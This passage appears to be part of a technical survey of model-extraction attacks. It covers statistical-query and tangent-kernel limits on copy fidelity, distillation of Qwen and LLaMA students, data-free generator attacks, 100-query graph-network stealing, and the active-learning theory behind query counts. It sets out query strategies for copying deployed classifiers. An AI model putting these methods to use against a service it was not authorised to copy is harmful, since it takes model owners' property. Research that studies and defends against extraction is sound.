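Jagielski and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for expecting low fidelity. It concerns *statistical-query* algorithms, which never look at individual examples. Following the definition in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020), such an algorithm submits a function ψ(x, y) of an input and its label, together with a tolerance τ (tau). It receives a number v that satisfies

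|E[ψ(x, f(x))] − v| ≤ τ,

where E is the average over the distribution of inputs. One such request might be for the share of inputs that have a positive first feature and the label +1, to within 0.01. A single statistical query therefore isn't a query in the sense used so far. To estimate one average to within τ, an attacker generally needs on the order of 1/τ² labelled examples.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, fits this description as it is usually idealised. Each step adjusts the weights using an average over many examples, and the idealisation includes some error in that average. Training on one example at a time with exact arithmetic can in principle avoid this restriction.

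The secret bit string from the first section shows why averages can be useless. Without noise, the answers from any wrong guess at the string match the target's exactly half the time on random inputs, whether the guess is wrong in one position or in fifty. The averages therefore don't show which guesses are close, and gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, proved that deep networks with random weights behave in a similar way. Their networks take n inputs, each −1 or +1, and every neuron outputs only the sign of its weighted sum. The proof follows a pair of inputs through the layers. If c is the cosine of the angle between them (1 for identical inputs, 0 for perpendicular ones), then one random layer changes it on average to

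μ(c) = (2/π) · arcsin(c).

Ignoring random fluctuations, two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have similarities of 0.71, 0.51, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.14 after each of the first five layers. Each later layer multiplies the similarity by roughly 0.64. After fifteen layers it is under 0.002, so the network's outputs for two quite similar inputs are almost unrelated.

Any function fixed in advance therefore has almost no correlation with a typical network of this kind, and the average squared correlation shrinks exponentially with the depth h. Each statistical query reveals very little, so an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance to beat random guessing by any fixed margin. With a realistic number of queries, its advantage over guessing is exponentially small. Das and colleagues show that this bound can't be improved much, since a simple linear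 function achieves an advantage of that order.

They also tested the conclusion on targets with up to 20 layers, using 10 million training examples per target and students with the target's architecture. They measured AUC, the chance that a student ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It fell from nearly 1 for shallow targets to 0.5, no better than guessing, for deep ones. Making the students wider or deeper didn't help.

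Little of this applies directly to the trained networks that people want to copy. The proof covers only sign units. For ReLU units, Das and colleagues showed that the cosine shrinks on average, but they left the exponential decay as a conjecture. In the experiments, they had to rescale the outputs of every layer, because otherwise most outputs of a deep random network cluster around 0 and the function becomes trivial to learn.

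A bigger problem is that the theorem predicts that a copy will fail at both accuracy and fidelity, but the SVHN copies were right on 97% of images. The two measures are the same for a random network because it has no task apart from its own labels. A trained target was produced by gradient descent, which succeeded because the task had regularities that averages can detect, and a second training run can find the same regularities. Training also tends to bring two pictures of a coat closer together inside the network, whereas random layers drive them apart.

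The theorem doesn't cover attackers who choose their inputs, either. They can find the secret string quickly by flipping one bit at a time, even though averages over random inputs don't help find it. Jagielski and colleagues accept this point. Their own attack for recovering weights compares answers at carefully chosen inputs and isn't a statistical-query algorithm. The theorem shows that attacks that only fit averages have no general guarantee of fidelity. It may also indicate how trained networks behave on unusual inputs, where training didn't constrain their answers, but nobody has proved that.

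### What the answers leave undetermined

Chance in training is one reason why copies diverge. Another is that a finite set of answers doesn't determine the whole function, and Zhang and colleagues analyse this one separately. They use the theory of the *neural tangent kernel*, which says that training a very wide network moves its weights so little that the output is approximately linear in the movement:

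f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · g(x).

Here θ₀ is the initial weights, θ is the weights after training, and g(x) is the gradient of the initial network's output with respect to its weights. Zhang and colleagues assume that the target and the copy start from the same θ₀, which removes one source of randomness in the Fashion-MNIST experiment. Their attacker also has the target's architecture, all its training inputs and the full scores.

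Under these assumptions, an answer depends only on how far the target's weights moved in the direction g(x). Suppose training moved the target's two weights by (3, 4). If g(x) points along the first axis for every input queried so far, the copy's weights move by (3, 0). The copy then matches the target on every queried input, but not on inputs whose gradient has a component along the second axis. One query with such a gradient is enough to recover the missing 4. In general, the copy's movement is the *projection* of the target's movement onto the directions that the queries cover.

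From this picture Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the *fidelity gap*, the share of inputs on which the two models give different labels. With N queries and K classes, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

A + 4K · MRC · √Tr(Θ) / (γN) + 3 · √(ln(2M₀/δ) / (2N)).

A is the share of queried inputs on which the copy fails to put the target's label ahead of the others by more than a chosen margin γ (gamma). A larger margin makes A bigger and the second term smaller. Θ is the matrix of products g(x) · g(x′) for all pairs of queried inputs, Tr(Θ) is the sum of its diagonal, and M₀ is a number that depends on γ, N, K and the size of the kernel. The last term allows for statistical error from having only N inputs.

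MRC stands for *Model Recovery Complexity*, defined as Δᵀ Θ⁻¹ Δ, where Δ lists how much training changed the target's outputs on those inputs. This formula gives the squared length of the projected change, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a distance between the copy's weight change and the target's. In the example, the squared length rises from 9 after the first query to 25 after the second, while the distance between the two changes falls from 4 to 0. MRC makes more sense as a measure of how far the target had to move from its random start to fit the data. A target that moved further computes a more complicated function, and the limit on the gap is looser.

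The limit is impractical to compute. The matrix alone took over 1,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10, so Zhang and colleagues estimate MRC from a few hundred inputs and use it only to rank models. They trained 16 architectures on each of five datasets, attacked all the models, and tested whether MRC could predict which of two models an attacker would copy more faithfully. Its predictions were correct for 88.89% of pairs from the same family of architectures but only 55.38% of pairs from different families, barely better than guessing.

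The target's accuracy had the opposite pattern, with 89.78% across families and 53.70% within them. A comparison program that used both measures was right for 89.58% of all pairs, against 85.00% with accuracy alone. So most of the predictive power comes from accuracy, as one would expect if most agreement comes from both models being right, and MRC adds some where accuracies are close. In one family of three networks, accuracy rose with size from 90.94% to 92.41%, MRC roughly doubled, and fidelity fell from 81.35% to 80.31%. The drop is small, but it goes against the general trend and in the direction expected from the increase in MRC.

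### Students of language models

Distilled language models show the same split between capability and agreement. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained Qwen-2.5 and LLaMA-3 students on larger models from the same families and tested them on 19 tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation improved maths results by 10.4% for the smallest Qwen student, which has half a billion parameters, and by 0.2% for a student with 7 billion.

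They also counted how often student and teacher gave the same final answer. Small students matched a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89.1% of problems in one set of simple arithmetic questions and 94.5% in another. But higher agreement wasn't associated with better performance. Across the six maths tests, the rank correlations between agreement and performance ranged from −0.09 to −0.63, and most were too weak to distinguish from chance. They measured similarity of reasoning by the overlap in wording between the two models' worked solutions. Distillation increased this overlap, but its correlation with performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 0.01.

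This result is a little strange because, by the bounds in the last section, better students of a good teacher should tend to agree with it more. One possible explanation is that "performance" in these correlations means the improvement from distillation, as it does in parts of the paper's discussion, and large students have little room to improve however closely they match the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which compares students trained on equal amounts of data, reports a strong positive correlation between agreement and the gain from distillation, although agreement never reached 100%. It is safer to conclude that students can benefit a great deal without fully matching their teachers than that matching is useless or harmful.

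Missing information can't fully explain the mismatch, because two of the three distillation methods that Ramesh and colleagues used rely on the teacher's full token probabilities, which customers of a commercial chat service rarely see. The student's size and training may also matter. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that the choice of inputs and the optimisation procedure both affect how closely a student matches its teacher. A student can still become capable when the teacher's answers contain some error. When Ramesh and colleagues added moderate random noise to the teacher's logits, one student's maths performance dropped by only 3.6%, although much heavier noise ruined it.

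Comparing final answers is a coarse measure for models that write text. *ResOPD* (2026), a distillation method, uses a finer one, the probability the teacher assigns to the student's own text. During one training run on maths, the average negative log-probability fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 per token, so the teacher's typical probability for a token the student wrote rose from about 63% to 70%. A student can raise this probability by becoming more like its teacher or by sticking to predictable wording, so a measure of variety is also needed.

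Some of the mismatch can come from randomness in the target. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) copies the decisions of a language-model agent that picks its actions at random according to its own probabilities. To measure how well the agent matched its own earlier choices, the study replayed 1,998 decisions 20 times each. In one of two conditions, the agent's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two possible actions) was about 0.77 to 0.80. A student that scores 0.75 in that condition therefore predicts the agent's choices nearly as well as rerunning the agent does. A student can even do better than a rerun. With the next-token probabilities in the last section, two draws from the target match about 51% of the time, while a copy that always answers "cat" matches the target 66.5% of the time.

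## What does the attacker need to know beforehand?

The attacker who copied the house-number classifier with 250 queries also had all 73,257 images from the target's training set, without their labels. Few real attackers would have those images. A query count therefore means little unless we also know what the attacker knew at the start. Jagielski and colleagues sort this prior knowledge into three categories.

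*Domain knowledge* is what the attacker knows about the task and its data. Someone copying an image classifier knows that shifting a photograph slightly shouldn't change its label, and may also have similar photographs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) divides attacks by whether the attacker has data from the target's domain, data from another domain, or no data.

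*Deployment knowledge* covers the target model's architecture, training procedure and training set. Many owners start from a public base model, such as Google's language model BERT, and train it further on their own data. An attacker who recognises the base already knows the architecture and has a rough version of many of the weights. Other attackers may not even know the model's input features, for example if a credit-scoring service calculates them from a customer's records.

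*Model access* covers the query budget, the inputs the service accepts and the kind of answer it returns. A service that accepts any grid of pixels gives an attacker more freedom than one that accepts only photographs of faces.

Each goal requires a different mix of this knowledge. For task accuracy, domain knowledge matters most. The copy can have a different architecture from the target and learn from hard labels, but the attacker needs either inputs like the target's or a very large number of queries. Fidelity requires inputs from the distribution on which the copy must match the target. Deployment knowledge helps less than one might expect, since attackers who knew everything except the GPU noise still produced copies that disagreed with the Fashion-MNIST target on about 6% of test images.

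An attacker needs no natural data to build a functionally equivalent copy. The weight-recovery attack by Jagielski and colleagues sends inputs along random lines. But it assumes that the target is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and that the service accepts arbitrary real numbers and returns logits with 64-bit precision. Later attacks need only hard labels, though *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can block them. The attacker has to see such a neuron switch off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

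### Is the target only a labelling service?

Many papers report making accurate copies with few queries. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that this accuracy comes mostly from the attacker's own data. To test this, they defined a baseline attacker who has a random share of the target's training inputs, queries the target on those alone, and trains a copy on the scores it returns. Their main targets were a CIFAR-10 classifier and a BERT model for MNLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

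| Share of the training inputs | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Target model | 95.54% | 83.64% |

They then trained the same copies on the target's hard labels, and again on the datasets' original labels, which took no queries to the target. All three versions had nearly the same accuracy, and the copies trained on the target's answers didn't learn noticeably faster. The results were similar on three more image datasets, which covered indoor scenes, bird species and everyday objects. Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker with even a little in-distribution data (data like the target's own) gets hardly anything from the target except labels, which other people could supply.

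Attackers can also send inputs unlike the target's data, such as random pixels or pictures from another dataset. These extra queries helped attackers who had very little real data, but a CIFAR-10 attacker with half the training set gained at most 1.4% from them.

Queries outside the range of real inputs can still help an attacker. Suppose a classifier splits the plane along the line y = αx, and all real inputs have x between 20 and 80. An attacker can find α from points near x = 5, because the same line continues there. If the owner bends the line below 20 and above 80, points in those regions no longer help the attacker find α.

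Shafran and colleagues made a similar change to their targets. The modified target answers normally if its confidence on a query is above a threshold. Otherwise it passes the query to a fake classifier, which returns plausible scores for a wrong class and treats similar inputs consistently, so the attacker can't easily spot the deception. The accuracy of attackers who relied on out-of-distribution queries then fell towards the baseline attacker's, and sometimes below it. The effect was weaker on MNLI, where even nonsense made of real words shares much of its vocabulary with genuine sentences.

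The modification also made the targets less accurate, because they misclassified some genuine inputs as out-of-distribution. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4% with a threshold of 75%, and to 60.4% with a threshold of 95%. Low thresholds preserved accuracy but barely hindered the attackers. Shafran and colleagues present the modification as an experiment, not a defence. It shows that out-of-distribution queries work only if the target's behaviour on them is related to its behaviour on real data. This seems to be true of ordinary targets, since such queries help attackers extract them.

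One of their supporting estimates is fragile because it depends mostly on how confident the model is in general. They count an image as in-distribution if the CIFAR-10 target's confidence is above 90%, and they calculate that only 0.00001% of random images qualify. But that figure comes from a version of the model that halves every logit before the softmax. For the original model, it is 59%.

The comparison of labels is also biased. The baseline attacker queries the target on inputs the target was trained on, and a network usually gives those the labels it learned from, so the answers could hardly be better than the original labels. In the ImageNet experiment, where the target had learned from other photographs, a copy trained on its answers was better than one trained on the original labels. Shafran and colleagues themselves found that full scores gave some benefit to attackers with 5% of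 the training data.

Still, they seem right that such an attacker is mainly buying labels. Using 2024 price lists, they calculate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 from Google or $2,400 from Amazon. Compared with paying Amazon for labels, an attacker who needs only 3,000 answers saves money if each query costs less than 80 cents, but one who needs 20 million saves money only if each costs less than $0.00012. At the 2019 prediction prices in the first section, 20 million queries would have cost $2,000 from Amazon and $10,000 from Microsoft, so the attack would have saved little or lost money.

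CIFAR-10 suits the critics' argument because anyone can recognise a cat or a lorry. Shafran and colleagues accept that for medical data, the target may be the cheapest source of labels. Expensive labels also make a model more worth copying, so the critique is weakest for some of the most attractive targets.

### Starting with no data

Attackers who have no data can't use the target simply as a labeler. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) first measured how much the choice of query data matters. Their CIFAR-10 target was 95.5% accurate. Querying it with CIFAR-100, whose pictures come from the same larger collection, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Querying it with house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits gave 37.2%. A house-number classifier was much easier to copy; even random noise gave a copy with over 84% accuracy.

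Their attack makes its own inputs with a *generator*, a network that turns random numbers into images. It alternates between two steps until the budget runs out:

1. The generator produces images and adjusts its weights to increase the disagreement between the target and the copy.
2. The generator produces new images, the target answers them, and the copy trains to reduce the disagreement.

Step 1 has a difficulty. To improve an image, the generator needs to know how the disagreement L changes when the pixels change, and this depends on the target's hidden weights. The attacker therefore nudges the image x by a small amount ε in a random direction u, queries the target again and computes

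(L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε.

A positive result means moving along u increases the disagreement, and a negative one means the generator should move the other way. Testing several directions gives a better estimate but takes more queries. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction per image, and 20 million with ten. When they reversed the sign at random half the time, the copy never exceeded 20% accuracy.

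With 2 million queries, the copy of the house-number classifier reached 95.2% accuracy, against 96.2% for the target. The copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.1% with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million. Twenty million is 400 queries for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set. These counts exclude the trial runs needed to tune the attack, and Truong and colleagues warn that the attack's accuracy can be sensitive to its settings.

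Later methods avoid the extra queries in step 1. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) trains several copies at once on hard labels and uses a generator to find images on which the copies disagree. At least one copy must differ from the target on each of these images, and finding them requires no queries.

An attacker without data also can't measure a copy's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues show that with the best earlier method on CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy swings widely during the attack. Stopping after 7.4 million queries gave a copy with 51.43% accuracy, while stopping after 8.8 million gave 74.10%, and the attacker couldn't tell which copy was better. Their method changes the generator more gradually, which keeps the copy's accuracy steadier. They report accuracy up to 10.3% higher than the earlier method under the same conditions.

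Some recent attacks described as data-free have far smaller query budgets. *DiMEx* (2026) typically allows fewer than 100,000 queries, and *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) allows 5,000 for CIFAR-10. Both get their images from *diffusion models*, image generators that someone else has already trained on real pictures. The attacker collects no data but still relies on the generator's extensive domain knowledge. That knowledge should help with everyday photographs, but probably less with a target that inspects X-rays of welds.

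### Copying a graph network with 100 queries

In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) study the reverse case, where the attacker has plenty of data but can make very few queries. A *graph neural network* classifies the nodes of a graph, such as researchers linked by joint publications. Its *backbone* combines each node's features with those of its neighbours into a list of numbers, and its *head* uses that list to assign the node a class.

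The attacker has an unlabelled graph from the same dataset as the target's and builds a backbone without any queries, so the copy contains no part of the target's backbone. If the target has to classify nodes it has never seen, a backbone with random, untrained weights is good enough. For small, fixed graphs, the attacker trains a backbone on the graph's own structure, which needs no labels. The attacker then groups the nodes into as many clusters as there are queries, asks the target for the hard label of the node nearest the centre of each cluster, and trains only the head on those labels.

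The table gives accuracies on two datasets, one of physicists linked by joint papers and one of posts on the discussion site Reddit. Every attack had 100 queries.

| Model | Physics | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole copy trained on random queries | 89.9% | 47.0% |
| Random backbone, random queries | 86.0% | 76.9% |
| Random backbone, chosen queries | 91.2% | 82.5% |
| Earlier data-free attack | 55.5% | 13.6% |

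The ready-made backbone raised accuracy by 30 points on Reddit but made the copy worse on Physics, where only the choice of queries put the copy slightly ahead of ordinary training. The data-free attack did badly partly because it was designed for 25,000 query nodes.

Podhajski and colleagues contrast their 100 queries on Physics with about 5,000 for the previous best method, but the difference looks smaller in their own results. When they gave two earlier methods the same 100 queries and the same architecture as their own copy, those methods reached 89.9% and 90.6%, although both also saw the target's internal representations of the nodes.

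Queries to graph networks are hard to count because the answer for one node depends on its neighbours, which the attacker also has to send. According to *Dagger* (2026), a later attack on graph networks, most of the published code for earlier attacks submits the full graph and returns the answers for only some of its nodes. An attack with a budget of 100 answers can therefore send many more than 100 nodes.

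### What zero queries would have achieved

A reported query count is easier to judge after subtracting from the result what the attacker could have achieved with no queries. In one of Shafran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker had 5,000 of the training images and filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with random pixels. A copy trained on full scores reached 82.56% accuracy.

Without querying the target, the same attacker could have paid people about $200 to label the 5,000 images, at Amazon's rate of 4 cents each. Original labels train a copy about as well as the target's answers do, so the result would have been close to the baseline attacker's 79.21%. The 50,000 queries therefore added only about 3.4 percentage points.

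How much accuracy the queries add depends on what the attacker could have done without them. If nobody else could label the images, the attacker would have had to guess among ten classes, with 10% accuracy, and the same queries would have added about 73 points. The attacker in Truong and colleagues' experiment had no images to label, so the 20 million queries added about 78 points. MixMatch's 250 queries on CIFAR-10 probably added little. Labelling those 250 images by hand would have cost $10, and the copy would probably have been about as accurate as the 88% it reached with the target's answers.

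Podhajski and colleagues don't report how well their method works with 100 true labels. On the Physics dataset, the target labels 96% of nodes correctly, so using true labels would probably have produced a similar copy.

For fidelity, the zero-query baseline is a model trained independently for the same task. In the ImageNet experiment, the 1.3 million queries added only about one percentage point of fidelity over such a model. For functional equivalence, the baseline is usually zero, because a collection of photographs doesn't reveal a network's weights. Unless the owner started from a public model, the attacker has to learn everything about the weights from the queries.

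## How is extraction related to active learning?

An attacker who pays for each answer and a researcher who pays people to label training data both want to buy as few labels as possible. Researchers reduce the number they need with *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which inputs get labels. In 1988, Dana Angluin analysed learners that make up their own inputs. Theorists have since worked out how many labels such learners need for many hypothesis classes, and those results apply directly to extraction.

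### Any query learner is an attack

Chandrasekaran and colleagues state that if an algorithm L can learn a hypothesis class F from membership queries, then there is an extraction attack on F. Specifically, if for every function f in F, L sends at most q(ε, δ) queries and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a function whose error is below ε, then there is an ε-extraction attack on F with complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ.

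To prove this, let the attacker run L. Whenever L requests the label of an input x, the attacker sends x to the prediction service and passes f(x) back to L. When L stops, the attacker keeps its output as the copy. L receives the same labels it would receive from any other labeller of f, so its guarantee still holds, and the copy's error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The attack makes the same number of queries as L.

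Conversely, an attack that succeeds on every target in F is a program that learns F from queries. The two problems therefore have the same query complexity, and lower bounds for learning also apply to extraction.

The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. The service must answer every input that L constructs, the target must belong to F, and both sides must measure error in the same way. L must also use only membership queries. Angluin's best-known algorithm doesn't meet this condition because it also uses *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a function and the oracle either confirms it or returns an input where it is wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no commercial service that answers equivalence queries, so an attacker would have to compare the copy with the target on sampled inputs instead.

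### Random, selected and constructed inputs

Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare learners with increasing freedom to choose their inputs. A *passive* learner gets labels for inputs drawn at random from the data distribution. A *pool-based* learner receives unlabelled random inputs and chooses which ones to have labelled. A learner with *membership query synthesis* can construct any input and request its label.

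Attackers can be any of these kinds of learner. An attacker who obtains a log of other customers' inputs and answers, or who has the target model label a random batch of photographs, is a passive learner. The attack on graph networks in the last section selected its queries from a pool by choosing the nodes nearest the cluster centres. The data-free attacks used a generator to construct their queries.

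Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat extraction as learning from constructed queries, because a prediction service accepts inputs that never occur naturally and they assume the attacker knows nothing about the data distribution. But such an attacker can't guarantee high fidelity on natural inputs because, as Wang and Dughmi point out, those inputs might all lie in places the learner never queried. Wang and Dughmi therefore also give the learner unlabelled samples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid the problem for halfspaces by measuring the distance between weight vectors, which doesn't depend on the data.

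### From one threshold to a hundred dimensions

Copying the toy spam filter to within 1% error took seven constructed queries or about 300 random examples. By the same reasoning, copying it to within any error ε takes about log₂(1/ε) constructed queries, or about ln(1/δ)/ε random examples with failure probability δ.

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 3,000 random examples or 10 constructed queries. For ε = 0.000001 and the same δ, it needs about 3 million random examples or 20 constructed queries. Each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the number of random examples by ten but adds only three or four queries.

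The binary search relied on messages being spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nearly all of them lie between 0.700 and 0.701, an interval of length 0.01 can contain almost every message. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) describes a method that solves this problem by using a pool of unlabelled messages. The learner sorts the pool by the messages' numbers and searches the sorted list for the place where the labels change. With 3,000 messages, this takes 12 labels, from which the learner can infer the other 2,988. The copy is then as good as one trained on 3,000 labelled messages, however the messages are distributed.

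Binary search can also find a line through the centre of a circle, which Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use as their first example of model stealing. Opposite points on the circle have opposite labels, so the label changes exactly once between 0° and 180°. Halving that range ten times gives the angle of the line to within 0.18°.

With d features, a halfspace through the origin has a weight vector w of length 1, which can be any point on the surface of a d-dimensional sphere. The answer to a query x shows whether w · x is positive, which rules out all candidates on one side of a plane through the sphere's center. The remaining candidates are the *version space*. A patch of radius ε covers roughly a share ε^(d−1) of the surface, so if each query halves the version space, it takes about (d − 1) · log₂(1/ε) queries to shrink it to that size. A good query also has to cut the version space across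 its longest direction, because a long, thin patch can have a tiny area and still contain very different classifiers.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a classic bound for passive learning of halfspaces, on the order of (d/ε) · log(1/ε) + (1/ε) · log(1/δ) examples. Active learners need about d · log(1/ε), although the proofs for learners that choose from a pool of examples assume well-behaved data, such as a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in d dimensions). For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, the leading terms are d/ε = 100,000 and d · log₂(1/ε) ≈ 1,000. Both leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so they show only roughly how many fewer examples active learning needs.

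### Nine cents for a linear classifier

To test the theory in practice, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained linear classifiers on standard datasets and extracted them from hard labels alone. They used an algorithm by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that estimates the version space after each answer and constructs a query to shrink it quickly. The largest target classified handwritten digits using 64 features. The attack brought the copy's weight vector within 10⁻⁴ of the target's after 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's 2019 prices. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, that was enough to extract most halfspaces from a service without defences. Their attacks always finished in under two minutes.

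The leading term predicts this result well, since 64 · log₂(10,000) is about 850. If the inputs were spread evenly in all directions, a copy whose weight vector was 10⁻⁴ away from the target's would disagree with the target on about 0.003% of them. Real inputs may cluster near the boundary, where small differences matter more, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues accept that the distance is often a poor guide to errors on real data.

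They also ran Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack. On a breast cancer dataset, it used over 900 queries and ended at a distance of 0.162, while the newer attack got below 10⁻⁴ with 400. The comparison is a little unfair because Lowd and Meek didn't design their attack to minimise this distance.

A *kernel support vector machine* (kernel SVM) has a curved boundary in the original space because it converts each input into a longer list of features and applies a linear classifier to that list. For some common kernels the list is infinitely long, so an attacker can't search through weight vectors as before. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues trained a copy on random inputs and then looked for useful new inputs by binary search between inputs with different labels, which required a query at every step.

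Chandrasekaran and colleagues moved the search to the attacker's own computer. Their attack generates many random inputs, picks the one closest to the current copy's decision boundary, and sends only that input to the target. It then retrains the copy and starts again. The table compares the two methods.

| Dataset | Older attack: queries | Accuracy | Newer attack: queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
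| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult (census records) | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

The newer attack used between 5 and roughly 225 times fewer queries. But on three of the four datasets its copies were three or four percentage points less accurate, and the older attack might have needed fewer queries to reach that lower accuracy. On the fourth, the census data, the newer attack used fewer queries and made a more accurate copy, though a target that can be copied with 48 labels probably had a very simple boundary. The results support choosing queries close to the boundary, but they don't show how many fewer queries this takes at equal accuracy.

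### Finding a secret that random examples hide

Choosing inputs can also reduce computation, as it did for the secret string s of n bits in the first section. Given an input string a, the target outputs ⟨a, s⟩, the parity of the number of positions where a and s both have a 1, flipped with probability p. Nobody knows how to compute s from random examples in polynomial time. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues mention an algorithm that uses only polynomially many examples, but its running time still grows like 2^(n/log log n).

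The query attack instead compares answers to pairs of strings that differ in one bit. Let uᵢ be the string with a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere, so that a + uᵢ is a with its i-th bit flipped. For each i, the attacker queries k such pairs with random a, and sets sᵢ to 1 if the answers differ in at least half of them and to 0 otherwise. This works because parity is linear:

⟨a + uᵢ, s⟩ = ⟨a, s⟩ + sᵢ (mod 2).

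The other n − 1 bits contribute equally to both answers and cancel out, so without noise the answers differ exactly when sᵢ is 1. Noise makes the comparison wrong only when it flips exactly one of the two answers. If the noise is independent for each query, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is less than one half whenever p is.

A standard tail bound (Hoeffding's inequality) then shows that the majority of k pairs gives the wrong bit with probability at most exp(−k(1 − 2p)⁴/2). To get all n bits right with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to take

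k = 2 · ln(n/δ) / (1 − 2p)⁴.

The attack sends 2kn queries, which grows like n · log n for fixed p and δ. For a secret of 1,000 bits with p = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, k is 36 and the total is 72,000 queries. With p = 0.4 the total rises to about 29 million, which is large, but the growth in n is still far slower than exponential.

If the noise is fresh on every query, it takes fewer queries to repeat uᵢ itself, whose correct answer is sᵢ, until the majority is clear. But many models always give the same answer to the same input, so repeating the query doesn't correct a wrong answer. Random pairs work for these models too. Both a and a + uᵢ are uniformly random strings, so if the target deviates from the parity on a fixed share p of all inputs, a pair contains a wrong answer with probability at most 2p, wherever the errors are. The majority is then reliable for any p below one quarter, which is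 also the condition in Vaikuntanathan and colleagues' proof. They note that a generalisation of the method proves the Goldreich–Levin theorem, a basic result in cryptography.

An attacker who can only select inputs from a pool can't use this method, because a random pool is very unlikely to contain two inputs that differ in exactly one position. Among a million random 100-bit strings, the expected number of such pairs is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

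### When the rare label is hard to find

Binary search has to start with one input on each side of the boundary. Finding these two inputs can take more queries than the search itself, and Dasgupta used this to show that choosing queries from a pool sometimes gives no real advantage.

In his example, the natural inputs lie on a circle and the target can be any line in the plane, whether or not it passes through the centre. With ε = 0.001, we can divide the circle into 1,000 arcs of equal probability. Each arc can be cut off by a line that makes the inputs on it negative and all the others positive. A positive answer rules out only the line whose arc contains the query. If the target is one of these 1,000 lines, picked at random, the learner must try about 500 arcs to have an even chance of finding the right one. Even with a bigger pool, the learner generally needs on the order of 1/ε labels,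 as it would with random examples.

The number of queries depends heavily on the target, however. Suppose the line labels 20% of the circle negative. Random queries find a negative input after five attempts on average, and two binary searches of about ten queries each then find both ends of the negative arc. In 2008 Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warned that lower bounds of order 1/ε "should be interpreted carefully" for this kind of reason. For a fixed target, the number of queries needed to find the rare label stays the same as ε shrinks, and they proved that active learning eventually needs far fewer than 1/ε labels. But if a fraud detector flags one payment in 10,000, an attacker with only 1,000 random queries will probably never see a flag.

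An attacker who can construct inputs can avoid the problem in Dasgupta's example by querying points outside the circle. Any line that crosses the data cuts off at least a third of the circumference of a circle with the same center and twice the radius, so three evenly spaced queries on this larger circle always find both labels. Binary search then locates the two points where the line crosses the larger circle, and these determine the line. The attack takes fewer than 50 queries for ε = 0.001.

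Constructing inputs doesn't always help. Suppose the target labels an input positive only if it lies in a short interval between 0 and 1. If the interval could be in any of 1,000 places, the attacker has to try them one by one, because a query that misses rules out only the place it tested. The table shows how the number of labels grows in the worst case, according to Wang and Dughmi.

| Target | Random inputs | Selected from a pool | Constructed |
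|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a line | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| Any line in the plane | 1/ε | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Interval | 1/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |

Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang showed in 2015 that a pool-based learner can manage with the logarithmic number of labels exactly when the class has a finite *star number*. This is the largest number of inputs for which, starting from some function in the class, switching to another function in the class can change the label of any one input without changing the others. The star number is 2 for thresholds, since only the nearest input on each side of the threshold can change alone. It is infinite for lines in the plane and for intervals, so a pool-based learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels for them in the worst case.

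Nobody has found an equivalent rule for constructed queries. Wang and Dughmi tried basing one on the number of queries needed to confirm the right answer to someone who already knows it. But they found a class where two such queries are always enough, while any learner that has to discover the answer needs a number that grows polynomially in 1/ε. They conjecture that fast learning is possible exactly when a constant number of queries can always halve the remaining possibilities. So an attacker facing an unfamiliar class of models may have no general way to tell whether the query count will be logarithmic.

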